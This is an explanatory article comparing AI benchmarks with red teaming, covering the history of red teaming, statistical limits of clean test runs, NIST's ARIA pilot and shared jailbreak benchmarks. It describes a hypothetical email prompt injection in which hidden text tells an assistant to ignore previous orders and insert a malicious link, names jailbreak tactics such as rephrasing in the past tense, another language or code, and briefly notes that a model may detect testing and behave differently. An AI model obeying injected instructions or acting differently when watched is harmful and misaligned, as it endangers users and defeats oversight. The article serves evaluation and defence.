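# AI benchmarks, AI red teaming, and how red-team results are reported to buyers and governments

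## Benchmarks, red teaming and the people who rely on their results

Benchmarks and red teaming are two common ways of testing the safety and security of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which testers run in the same way on every system. For example, a benchmark might have 500 chemistry questions with an answer key and score each system by the percentage it answers correctly. Red teaming is a structured search for ways to make an AI system fail or cause harm, carried out by people or programs acting as adversaries. A red-teamer might try to coax a chatbot into giving instructions for a burglary.

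Benchmark and red-team results reach people who took no part in the testing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to guide, notes that companies and governments partly rely on benchmarks and similar evaluations when making highly consequential decisions about releasing models. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) observes that companies also often advertise new products as red-teamed.

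A benchmark score is fairly easy to pass on because a second organisation can run the same tasks and compare scores. A red-team result depends on much more. Bengio and colleagues list factors that can change it, including the team's make-up and instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the model's access to tools. Testers record these details in many different ways, or leave them out.

### The parts of a test

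*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team and includes a hypothetical attack on an office assistant that summarises a user's email. The assistant runs on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. A scammer sends the user a message with hidden instructions to ignore all previous orders and output a malicious link. When the user asks for a summary, the assistant includes the link. The attack works because language models often fail to separate the operator's instructions from the user's data.

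The target system is the model being tested together with its instructions, filters, tools and settings at the time. Here that means the whole email assistant, including its access to the mailbox. Testing the model alone can miss weaknesses in the rest of the system. In a real operation, for example, Bullwinkel and colleagues found a way into an AI video-processing service through an out-of-date copy of FFmpeg, a common piece of video software.

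A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill, time and number of tries they have. In the email case, the attacker might be a scammer with no special skill who can send the victim any number of messages for a week but cannot log in to the account. A stronger attacker may get a different result from the same system. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, therefore suggests grading red-teaming specifications by opponent, from persistent groups outside any government up to highly resourced nation states. The attack goal is the harmful outcome, which here is to get a malicious link in front of the user, whatever wording the scammer uses.

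A judge, which can be a person, a rule or another model, must then decide whether the attack worked. In the email case, a rule that searches the summary for the link would be enough, but often a simple rule won't work. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2024) followed a red-teaming contest at that year's DEF CON, a leading hacker conference, where a team of human judges worked all weekend to assess every submission by hand.

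Participants in the DEF CON contest attacked a single language model that came with a model card, which set out how the model and its safeguards should behave. "Model card" and "system card" are both names for a model report, the document a developer publishes or files about a model's tests and risks. A flaw is any condition or behaviour that breaks a safety, security or use policy, even if it has not caused harm. The contest organisers counted any behaviour that significantly violated the model card as a flaw. A finding is one documented failure, with the evidence for it. Participants had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs, because a language model can answer the same input differently each time and a single bad answer was too little evidence.

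### From war games to language models

The "red" in "red team" comes from Kriegsspiel, a table-top game that the Prussian army took up in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*). During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US government with a red side playing the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the US military's formal use of "red team" as far back as the 1960s. In the 1980s the National Security Agency brought the idea to computing, with independent evaluators who played the attacker against classified systems. In computer security, a red team is still roughly that, a group of skilled people who try, with permission, to break into a network or a building. Microsoft's AI red team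 dates from 2018, and at first it looked mainly for ordinary security holes and for inputs that fool image or text classifiers.

Earlier research had used crowdworkers to attack chatbots. Two studies in 2022 extended the method, one using a program as the attacker and the other using people. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write questions for a large chatbot and a classifier to judge whether each reply was offensive. The chatbot replied offensively to 3.7% of half a million questions, which produced 18,444 failures without anyone writing a test question by hand. The researchers then trained the attacking model to draw out offensive replies. In one setting its success rate passed 40%, but most of its questions exploited the same weakness, with 78% containing the word "invisible", as in asking the chatbot what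 it would do if it were invisible.

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States. The crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant, tried to make it behave badly, and rated their own success from 0 to 4. They produced 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and four types. Among models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer, larger models were harder to attack than smaller ones. The other three types showed no such trend.

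The same study gave early evidence that people disagree about whether an attack has succeeded. Three reviewers reread a sample of 1,000 conversations, and their ratings agreed only weakly with the original attackers', scoring 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the ratings to yes or no raised the figure to 0.49. About 50 of the workers also produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Controlling for this did not significantly change the main results, but the dataset still largely records the habits of a few dozen people. Ganguli and colleagues found no shared norms for releasing red-team findings, so they decided largely on their own to publish the attacks.

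Governments quickly adopted the term "red teaming". In 2023, the White House was a partner in a public red-teaming event at DEF CON, and a US executive order on AI required developers to share the results of their red-team safety tests. Gillespie and colleagues note that the government has since rescinded the order, but they expect red teaming to return in later attempts at regulation.

### What counts as red teaming

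The executive order defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues object that this leaves most practical questions open, including which failures count, who should take part, what resources they should have, and how they should document what they find. They compared six exercises, five at AI companies and one at DEF CON, and found that these differed in purpose, threat model, participants and what was done with the results. Only three of the six made specific examples of harmful behaviour public. They conclude that red teaming may be useful as a broad idea, but that offering it as the answer to every regulatory worry "verges on security theater".

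The vagueness is a practical problem for a reporting standard. If two organisations use the same word for different activities, they can fill in the same form correctly and still produce records that nobody can compare. Standards bodies have their own definitions, but practitioners disagree about at least four boundaries.

CSET (2025), drawing on a workshop it held in December 2024 with people from universities, government and industry, finds the distinction between red teaming and capability elicitation particularly unclear. Capability elicitation means testing a system to learn what it can do, and CSET notes that people often use the two terms interchangeably. They are easy to confuse because the same test can serve both purposes. If a tester gets a model to explain a step in making a toxin, the transcript is evidence about both what the model knows and whether its safeguards hold, and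 a developer worried about misuse needs both. To separate the two, CSET suggests that testers assessing safeguards could always run the exercise on an unguarded version of the model as well. If the unguarded version gives a correct and dangerous answer, a refusal from the guarded version is stronger evidence that the safeguards work.

People also disagree about whether red teaming needs an adversary. Workshop participants generally agreed that it involves adversarial methods, but CSET reports that some red-teamers and researchers reject this as a general rule. Microsoft's practice is consistent with their view, because its team also plays ordinary users, including people in distress who turn to a chatbot for help. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user stumbles on it than when an attacker works to extract it. In one operation, the team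 gave an image generator prompts such as "a secretary" and "a boss", without stating a gender, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

That operation resembles a small benchmark, and automation makes red teaming more like benchmarking. Chouldechova and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that more automated approaches make red teaming harder to distinguish from safety benchmarking. Bullwinkel and colleagues insist on the distinction, arguing that a benchmark can only measure harms that somebody has already defined, while a red team can find new ones, which may later become the subject of a benchmark. This is a good reason to keep both activities, but it is less helpful for classifying a program that sends a fixed list of hostile prompts to a model, which has the purpose of a red team and the form of a benchmark.

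The widest disagreement is over how much red teaming should examine beyond the model itself. At DEF CON in 2024, CSET found that "AI red-teaming" had become shorthand for attacking a language model by typing prompts into it. Majumdar and colleagues think the practice has narrowed. They say red teaming began as a way to challenge the assumptions behind a plan, and that looking for faults in a finished model comes too late to do that. Many failures start with decisions that no prompt will expose, such as whether the problem needed AI, whose data went into the system, or how users will move to something else when it closes. They would spread red teaming over seven stages, from the first idea to retirement, and involve managers, lawyers and specialists in the field of use. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) supports them, describing current work as covering narrow slices of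 risk that are easy to measure, fit regulatory compliance or have caused public controversy. But such a broad definition makes results hard to standardise. For example, a meeting that persuades a company to drop a product may be excellent red teaming under this definition, but it has no attack goal and no successful attacks to count.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) also wants testers to look beyond the model, but proposes treating AI red teaming as a branch of security red teaming. It argues that real attackers exploit whichever weakness is easiest, whether it lies in the AI or in the ordinary software around it. It cites a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on security red teams. None of the security teams had exploited an AI component, and none of the AI teams reported scanning a system or exploiting its conventional software, so each community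 was leaving part of the system untested. Security teams also have decades of experience with written rules of engagement, detailed threat models and procedures for disclosing weaknesses, which AI testers often lack.

Opponents of this view argue that AI differs in kind from other software and needs its own institutions, partly because many AI weaknesses have no known fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, slightly altered images that fool a classifier, for over a decade with little progress on a defence. Sinha and colleagues reply that conventional computing has lasting weaknesses too, such as Spectre, a class of faults in modern processors. Their argument is most convincing for systems like the email assistant, where an intruder has something to steal. It is less convincing for the image generator that draws every secretary as a woman, because there is no intruder to imitate.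 Sinha and colleagues call the imitation of adversaries the defining feature of red teaming, whereas Majumdar and colleagues say that nobody should see red teaming as strictly adversarial. Anyone writing a standard will have to choose between these positions or provide for both.

### Three readers, three decisions

The developer has to decide what to repair. At Microsoft the red team identifies risks but leaves product teams to reduce them, so a finding must make sense to engineers who did not take part in the test. They need the exact inputs, the version of the system and the steps in order. The FFmpeg problem was simple to hand over. The product team updated the component and moved it into an environment with no network access. A harmful answer from a model is harder to hand over. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that after one successful prompt the testers may not know how often it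 would work again, why it worked, or which other prompts would do the same.

A buyer, such as a hospital choosing between two assistants that summarise patient records, cannot fix either product, so it has to decide which one to buy, if any, and on what conditions. It needs results from tests on a system close to the one it would use, because the same model is far less risky when it helps with creative writing than when it handles medical records. It also needs to compare the products, but red-team results can mislead because a long list of findings may mean either a weak product or a thorough team. CSET notes that it would be valuable to be able to say that one system "was red-teamed well in comparison to" another, but there are no agreed best practices for judging this.

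A regulator must decide whether a system's risk to the public is acceptable, and whether to allow the system, restrict it or demand stronger safeguards. The developer's tests may have addressed different concerns. CSET notes that a company with a commercial product may care most about false outputs and banned content, while organisations concerned with national security look for harm to a whole society, such as help with biological weapons. A regulator therefore has to know what the testers left out, and must not take "red-teamed" to mean "safe", because red teaming can find weaknesses but cannot prove there are none. The most useful details may also be the hardest to obtain. Public reports on the national-security exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied omitted the specific harmful behaviour because it was considered too sensitive to share without a responsible way of disclosing it.

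## How a benchmark and a red-team exercise produce different evidence

Suppose a company is testing a meal-planning chatbot that must never suggest a dish containing something the user is allergic to. For a benchmark, the company writes 500 requests, each naming an allergy, and a program checks every recipe for forbidden ingredients. For a red-team exercise, the company gives five testers two days to get a dangerous recipe out of the chatbot by any means they like.

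| Step | Benchmark | Red-team exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | All 500 requests, the chatbot's settings and the scoring rule | The attack goal, the threat model and the time allowed |
| Who chooses the next input | Nobody: the list is complete before the test begins | The tester, after reading the last answer |
| When testing stops | After request 500, whatever has happened | When time or money runs out, or when the testers think they have enough |
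| How answers are scored | By the same rule every time | By a judge who looks at each suspected failure |
| What comes out | A failure rate, such as 10 in 500 | A list of findings, with the inputs that produced them |

Benchmarks and red-team exercises produce different evidence mostly because a red-teamer can choose each input in response to the system's earlier answers, while a benchmark's inputs are fixed in advance. If a chatbot refuses to suggest satay to someone with a peanut allergy, a red-teamer can ask again for a "groundnut" sauce, or mention the allergy once and bring up dinner twenty messages later. Bengio and colleagues count this freedom to adapt to the particular system as a key advantage of red teaming. A benchmark tester who notices the same weakness has to keep to the list, because changing it would give the next chatbot a different test. *Operationalizing a Threat Model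 for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) compares benchmarking to running the prepared checks that programmers repeat after every change to their software, and red teaming to discovering a bug and writing a new check for it.

### An estimate and an existence proof

A benchmark score estimates average behaviour on a stated set of tasks. If a company's chatbot fails on 10 of 500 allergy requests, that result describes only those 500. The company can say that the chatbot fails on about 2% of allergy requests in general only if the 500 resemble the others. *Comparison requires valid measurement* draws a parallel with clinical trials, where the survival rate is a fact about the patients in the trial, but calling the treatment better is a claim about patients outside it.

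A red-team result also depends on what the testers counted. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, looks at the model report for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic reported that for 4 of 328 held-out prompts, the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. If the prompts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those responses were harmful. That figure would be the closest to users' experience, because users receive individual responses.

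A red-team finding is what *Comparison requires valid measurement* calls an "existence proof". If the testers can show a conversation in which the chatbot recommends satay to someone with a peanut allergy, and can reproduce it, then the claim that it never does so is false, however many benchmark questions it answers well. But the finding doesn't provide a failure rate. If the testers sent 300 messages and got 12 dangerous recipes, the resulting 4% describes little beyond their two days of testing, because it depends on whether they repeated a trick that worked or dropped it after one success to look for another.

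### When a benchmark finds no failures

A system that fails no trials in a benchmark may still have a failure rate above zero. Let *p* be the true failure rate and *n* the number of independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%, since any higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is very close to 3/*n* for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

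So 300 clean trials put the upper bound at 1%. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, it takes exactly 29 clean trials to bring the bound below 10%, 299 to bring it below 1%, and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%. Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes about ten times as many trials.

How much a benchmark run without failures tells you depends on how rare the harm is. Kaur applies the bound to AdvBench, a widely cited public set of 520 harmful requests. A run with no failures gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, which is useful if the concern is a harm that occurs in one prompt in 100. But a system that fails once in every 1,000 prompts would still pass AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time. Kaur examined eight test sets, the largest with 2,100 prompts, and none was big enough to bring that chance below 5%.

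Kaur also argues, correctly, that a clean benchmark can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. The calculation compares two possibilities, that a system fails on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%. Over 520 prompts, the higher rate would produce about five failures on average and the lower rate between two and three. Seeing no failures shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. Seeing one failure also shifts them towards the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because one is fewer than either rate would produce on average. Since both results favour the lower rate, the calculation does not show that a clean run outweighs evidence for the higher one.

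For rarer harms, a clean run and a single failure point in opposite directions, but both are weak evidence. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean run shifts the odds by a factor of 1.3 towards the lower rate, and one failure shifts them by a factor of 1.5 towards the higher. Kaur separately considers whether a system can produce the harmful output at all. A reproduced failure is strong evidence that it can, while a clean run provides almost no evidence either way.

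The 3/*n* bound also requires independent trials, and benchmark prompts often aren't independent. People write them by varying a few templates, so a system that handles one prompt well will probably handle others from the same template well too. Kaur works through a case in which prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results within a family. The effective sample size is then only about 29% of the number of prompts. If AdvBench's 520 prompts were correlated in this way, they would count as roughly 150 independent prompts, and the upper bound would rise from 0.57% to about 2%.

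The trials must also come from the stated population. Kaur compared AdvBench and another public set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is a good reason not to apply a benchmark's bound to everyday use. The finding is weaker evidence about attacks, because the queries were a sample of ordinary use, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

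### When a red team finds nothing

If the five testers send 300 messages and get no dangerous recipe, it would be a mistake to put 300 into the formula and report a failure rate below 1%.

The tries are not independent, because each tester decides what to send after seeing what happened before. A team that settles early on one idea may send 300 versions of it, just as the attacking model in Perez and colleagues' work kept using the word "invisible". When each try builds on the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial, however many messages it contains. The same formula with *n* = 1 gives an upper bound of 95%, which is hardly worth reporting. Even ten campaigns without a successful attack, each by a new team with no shared notes, would lower the bound only to 26%. These figures bound the chance that another campaign of the same kind would succeed, and don't measure how often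 a user's message leads to harm.

A red team's attempts are also not a sample of future attacks. Attackers will have methods that nobody has thought of yet, and an attacker who finds a message that works can reuse and share it. A failure that only one message in a million would trigger is very rare on average, but it can happen repeatedly once someone has found that message. Bengio and colleagues warn that red teams also often miss existing faults, particularly when they have little access or few resources.

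Software security has had a similar argument for years about fuzzing, in which a program sends huge numbers of generated inputs to another program to see whether it breaks. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) examines what we should believe after 300 hours of fuzzing have found nothing. An ecologist can estimate the number of fish in a lake by taking two catches and counting the fish that appear in both. The paper argues that this method won't work for vulnerabilities found by fuzzing, because it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause, and because the two samples are not independent. It concludes that fuzzing provides little or no evidence about what remains undiscovered.

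*STADS* (2018) offers a more hopeful approach, treating each new path through a program as a new species and estimating the chance that the next input will reveal another. A standard method, the Good-Turing estimator, divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of inputs tried. If almost every species has already turned up many times, few are likely to be left. Since a new vulnerability would lie on a new path, the estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that such an estimate holds only for an attacker whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's.

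This approach could suit an automated red team that keeps generating prompts in the same way, if someone can define what counts as a new kind of answer. It is a poor fit for people who change tactics as they learn, and it offers no assurance about an attacker more persistent than the testers.

### The ARIA 0.1 pilot

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), tried both methods on the same applications in a pilot called ARIA 0.1, and added a third test in which people used the applications in the ordinary way. In the report on the pilot, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe seven applications from five organisations. Each application took on one or more of three scenarios, which were harmless stand-ins for more serious risks:

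- TV Spoilers had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, as a stand-in for protecting private or dangerous information.
- Meal Planner had to respect the user's dietary needs, as a stand-in for the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias.
- Pathfinder had to give travel advice, as a stand-in for the risk that a model confidently states something false.

The fixed-prompt test, which NIST calls model testing, had only three prompts for TV Spoilers, eight for Meal Planner and five for Pathfinder. NIST told the red-teamers to "break" each application's guardrails, for example by getting Pathfinder to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. An application also broke its guardrails if it withheld information that the user was allowed to have. The field testers planned a meal or a trip to suit themselves and stopped when they had what they needed.

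Both groups then filled in questionnaires, and seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues, producing 1,582 annotations. The annotators had some difficulty with the labelling. Of 964 annotations about risk, 185 recorded a broken guardrail, 445 recorded none, and in 111 the annotator could not tell.

NIST combined the results in a scoring tree called the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works, using data from 51 red-teamers, 19 field testers and 196 annotated sessions. Every annotation and questionnaire answer becomes a number from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. The tree averages the answers to each question, then averages across questions to give one score for the annotators and one for the testers. The mean of those two is the score for red teaming or for field testing. Tests with fixed prompts have no testers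 to question, so they use only the annotators' score. The overall score is the highest of the three test scores. NIST published example scores for three applications.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

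The table's scores can be compared only within a row. NIST warns that comparisons between the applications "are not meaningful", because each one does a different task. The scores 2.88 and 6.30 are therefore no reason to think that the Pathfinder application is safer than the Meal Planner one.

Within a row, the fixed-prompt score could be better or worse than the red-team score. The fixed-prompt results alone suggested that Pathfinder had almost no problems and that Meal Planner did rather badly, while the red-team results were less extreme for both. Some of the gap might come from the scoring, since the red-team and field scores include testers' opinions and some extra annotation questions. But averaging only the five annotation questions that appear in all three tests gives similar results. Pathfinder then scores 0.72 on fixed prompts, 3.04 under red teaming and 2.13 in field testing,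 and Meal Planner scores 6.30, 3.41 and 2.84.

TV Spoilers does change. On the five shared questions it scores 2.29, 3.74 and 2.88, so red teaming replaces field testing as its worst result. Its field score was high in large part because testers found the application unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying, which is a different problem from leaking a secret.

Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for Meal Planner's poor showing on fixed prompts. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the model may handle automated prompts badly when they are sent one at a time, or the prompts may not have resembled real meal planning. The prompts make the last two reasons quite plausible. Several begin like replies in the middle of a conversation ("Ok, thanks"), and one asks for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better". The annotators' worst scores were 9.00 for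 basic functionality and 7.00 for response quality, compared with 5.33 for broken guardrails. Much of the 6.30 therefore reflects poor functionality and poor responses.

The tree's top score is the maximum of its branches' scores. This is cautious, because two good results cannot offset a bad one. It also means that eight odd prompts determined Meal Planner's top score, and nothing the red-teamers or field testers found affected it. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the high scores came from small samples.

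A smaller choice, to use the median across questions instead of the mean for the field testers' questionnaire answers, decided the top score for TV Spoilers. With the mean, the field-testing score would have been about 3.46, and the red-team score of 3.55 would have become the top score. Readers can work this out only because NIST published the lower levels of the tree. Mark Przybocki of NIST told GovCIO Media, for *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, that the tree lets evaluators zoom in.

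CoRIx scores do not yet include a margin of error, which is one reason Greenberg and colleagues decline to rank the models. The difference between 3.39 and 2.80 for Meal Planner could easily be due to chance.

Field testing fills a gap left by model testing and red teaming. In an overview of the programme, NIST points out that neither method can directly show whether failures happen in normal use. The pilot was too small to settle this either. If a problem affected one user in ten, there would be about a one-in-seven chance that none of 19 field testers encountered it. NIST has continued with the approach, and in September 2026 it published a manual for planning similar evaluations.

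### What weakens each method

A benchmark becomes less useful if its questions are in a model's training data, because the model may reproduce answers it has already seen and score too high. This is called contamination. Even without contamination, developers can tune a system to the test until its score no longer measures what it was meant to. Greenberg and colleagues hope that publishing a whole tree of scores will make both problems less likely, though the pilot did not test this.

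Benchmarks also saturate: systems score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between them. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives the example of MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images that was once a standard test for image classifiers and is now too easy. Saturation is more worrying in a safety benchmark, because a model that refuses every prompt in a public set may have learned to avoid harm or only to refuse those particular wordings. Kaur points to published attacks that get past refusals by putting the request in the past tense, in another language or in code.

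The obvious remedy is to keep the questions secret. Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold test sets under controlled access, and NIST has started to do something similar. Bordoloi (2026), in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*, reports that the new programme tests models on data their developers have not seen, beginning with image analysis. However, outsiders can't check hidden questions for mistakes. Readers can see that the Meal Planner prompts are strange only because NIST printed them. A secret test set also won't help if a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently. Red teams face the same problem.

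A red team's results depend heavily on who is in it. *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (2021) observes that conventional security red teaming is usually done once, at high cost, and relies on the testers' skill and ingenuity, so it does not support statistical conclusions. Srivastava and colleagues, who work at the IT company Infosys, write that manual red teaming is slow and inconsistent and can miss whole routes of attack.

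They recommend automation, which allows more tries in the same time but does not guarantee that the tries will be varied. A report of 50,000 attacks may describe 50,000 versions of a few ideas. NIST asked its red-teamers more informative questions: how many attacks they had tried, how much effort a success took, what their strategy was and whether they had to change it. Without answers to questions like these, a reader cannot tell a strong system from one that was tested with little effort.

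### Should red teaming become more like measurement?

Many people who work on testing regard benchmarks and red teaming as complementary. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests that developers run benchmarks often, since they cost little to run once they exist, and call in a red team when the scores get worse. As the paper says, this depends on benchmark and red-team scores rising and falling together. ARIA gives some reason to doubt that they do, since Pathfinder's score of 0.72 on fixed prompts would not have led anyone to call in a red team. However, three applications with three different tasks are far too few to show whether the scores generally agree.

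Others want red teaming to meet the standards of measurement. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by a group at Microsoft, argues that anyone who compares systems by attack success rate is measuring something and should say exactly what it is. The paper says red teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour need not produce measurements. It also quotes Anthropic's description of red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can be a precursor to automated, quantitative tests.

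Kaur shows how to measure the evidence from a red team that finds nothing. The calculation uses the campaign's chance of success against a dangerous system and its chance against an acceptable one. If these are 90% and 10%, a failed campaign is nine times as likely with an acceptable system as with a dangerous one. Such a failure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts for a harm that occurs once in 1,000. If the chances are 90% and 85%, the campaign would usually succeed against either system, and a failure shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur made up these percentages as an illustration, and real ones are scarce.

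Testers can estimate the first number by running the same campaign against a model they already know to be dangerous. The unguarded model that CSET suggested testing alongside the guarded one could serve this purpose. Kaur says AI laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them. The second number is harder to obtain because someone must first establish that a system is acceptable.

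All this takes time that a team could spend looking for new failures. Repeating a campaign with fresh people and no shared notes is statistically sound but an inefficient way to explore, because the second team will rediscover much of what the first one found. For a developer who wants a list of failures to fix, the complementary view seems right, and a finding needs only enough repetition to show that it is real. The case for measurement is much stronger when a company uses a clean red-team result to sell a product. The buyer should ask how often the same team, given the same time, succeeded against a system known to be vulnerable.

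## How red-team attacks are turned into benchmarks

A red team's findings can become the questions in a benchmark. Suppose one of the five people testing the meal-planning chatbot asks for a "groundnut" sauce and gets it to recommend satay to someone with a peanut allergy. The company can build a lasting test from that one conversation:

1. The tester records the exact messages, the chatbot's answer, and the version and settings at the time.
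2. Colleagues write similar cases about other allergens with less familiar names, such as casein, a milk protein, until they have 200.
3. They fix a scoring rule. Here, a program checks each recipe against a list of every name for the allergen.
4. The company runs the 200 cases, repairs the chatbot and runs them again.
5. It repeats the run on every new release, and adds cases when red-teamers find something new.

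The company can now check a repair in minutes, without hiring five people for another two days, and it can run the same 200 cases on a rival's chatbot. The similar cases also expose a repair that is too narrow. If an engineer only adds "groundnut" to a list of banned words, that will block the original attack but not the casein cases.

The company no longer has an adversary who adapts. Developers can also train the chatbot to pass the 200 cases without making it better at spotting allergens in general.

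### Ready-made tests and adaptable harnesses

How closely a benchmark reproduces a real attacker's behavior depends partly on the software used. Of the 23 red-teaming tools and resources CSET surveyed, 18 could run tests on a target system, and the other five only helped testers, for example by generating prompts.

CSET places the tools on a scale from convenient to customisable. Benchmark-style tools such as Nvidia's Garak are at the convenient end. They come with their own prompts and can run many of them at once. Their threat model is fixed, and they may not be able to test a conversation in which the attacker responds to the system's answers. They also cover new attacks only if a developer keeps adding them, and many of the tools no longer have an active developer.

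Test harnesses, which send tasks to a system, collect its answers and score them, are among the more customisable tools. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, works with many kinds of AI system, but the red team has to supply the prompts and write code for any test of its own. A team without programmers will therefore probably have to accept a threat model that somebody else chose. A hospital whose main worry is a wrong dose, for example, could end up with a tool that tests for leaked passwords.

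In CSET's survey, more than half of the tools used an AI model as the judge. None explicitly supported human scoring, and CSET found nothing in their documentation about how reliable the AI judges were. A biased judge is a particular problem in a benchmark because it repeats the same mistake on every system and every release. Someone else could check the judge's decisions from a full log of prompts and answers, but not from an attack success rate alone.

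### Shared benchmarks for jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get around a system's safeguards. HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024, gave researchers a standard way to measure jailbreaks and the defences against them. Later that year, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues) included it in a collection of five safety benchmarks and tested 24 language models on them. Another of the five, AnthropicRedTeam, reuses attacks from crowdworkers whom Ganguli and colleagues recruited in 2022.

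Few developers were running such tests. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a review which found that, by March 2024, developers and others had evaluated leading models on only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. Developers that did report safety results usually relied on a narrow set of tests they had chosen themselves.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, is trying to build a jailbreak benchmark that the whole field can share, and published a draft, version 0.5, in October 2025. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. The system first answers 1,200 plainly worded prompts in twelve categories of harm, and a judge marks each answer to measure how often they are acceptable. A program then rewrites every prompt with every attack tactic in the set, all of them publicly known. The same judge marks the answers to the rewritten prompts, with the original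 prompt in view.

The benchmark's main result is the drop in the share of acceptable answers, which MLCommons calls the Resilience Gap. If a system answered 95% of the plain prompts acceptably but only 80% of the rewritten ones, its gap would be 15 percentage points. Measuring both shares separates the effect of the attacks from weaknesses the system already had.

MLCommons also grades each system on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent, by comparing its rate of unacceptable answers with that of a reference system. According to the results page for the *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 of 39 text systems received a lower grade under attack than on the plain prompts. Of these, 29 fell by one grade and six by two. No system was graded above Good under attack. Buyers cannot use these results to choose a product because MLCommons withheld the systems' names, as it does for all benchmarks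 still in development.

The judge was also error-prone. In a trial on 921 items, it accepted 17.1% of the unacceptable answers and rejected 29.7% of the acceptable ones. If those rates applied to every system, a system that never gave an unacceptable answer would still appear to fail on almost 30% of the attacks. But at least two systems earned a grade of Good under attack, which requires a failure rate below 23.1% on the published scale. The judge must therefore have been more accurate on some systems' answers than on others', which makes differences between systems hard to interpret.

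Goel and colleagues planned to release version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark in early 2026. In February MLCommons (2026) published a method instead, and stressed that it was "not a Benchmark release". Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that scores were held back because the judge's average accuracy hid large differences between kinds of attack. A low score might therefore reflect a weak system or a judge that could not handle the answers. In June 2026 MLCommons still listed the benchmark as a version 0.5 draft.

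Maple and colleagues also criticise how people choose attacks. Informal collections contain mostly famous attacks and very few of the less visible kinds. If the collection changes between two rounds of testing, a better score may mean a stronger system or merely easier attacks. They propose sorting attacks by how they work, with exactly one category for each prompt, and sampling from every category. Testers would also check the judge's accuracy separately for each kind of attack.

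This would make it much clearer what a score covers, but the method excludes conversations of more than one turn and attacks hidden in outside material, so it wouldn't cover the scammer's message to the email assistant.

### Competitions that supply new attacks

Developers may already have trained their models to resist publicly known attacks. Gray Swan, an AI security company, collects new attacks through public competitions with cash prizes. Since September 2024, it has run 19 competitions involving 147 models and 8.5 million conversations, and paid out more than $1 million.

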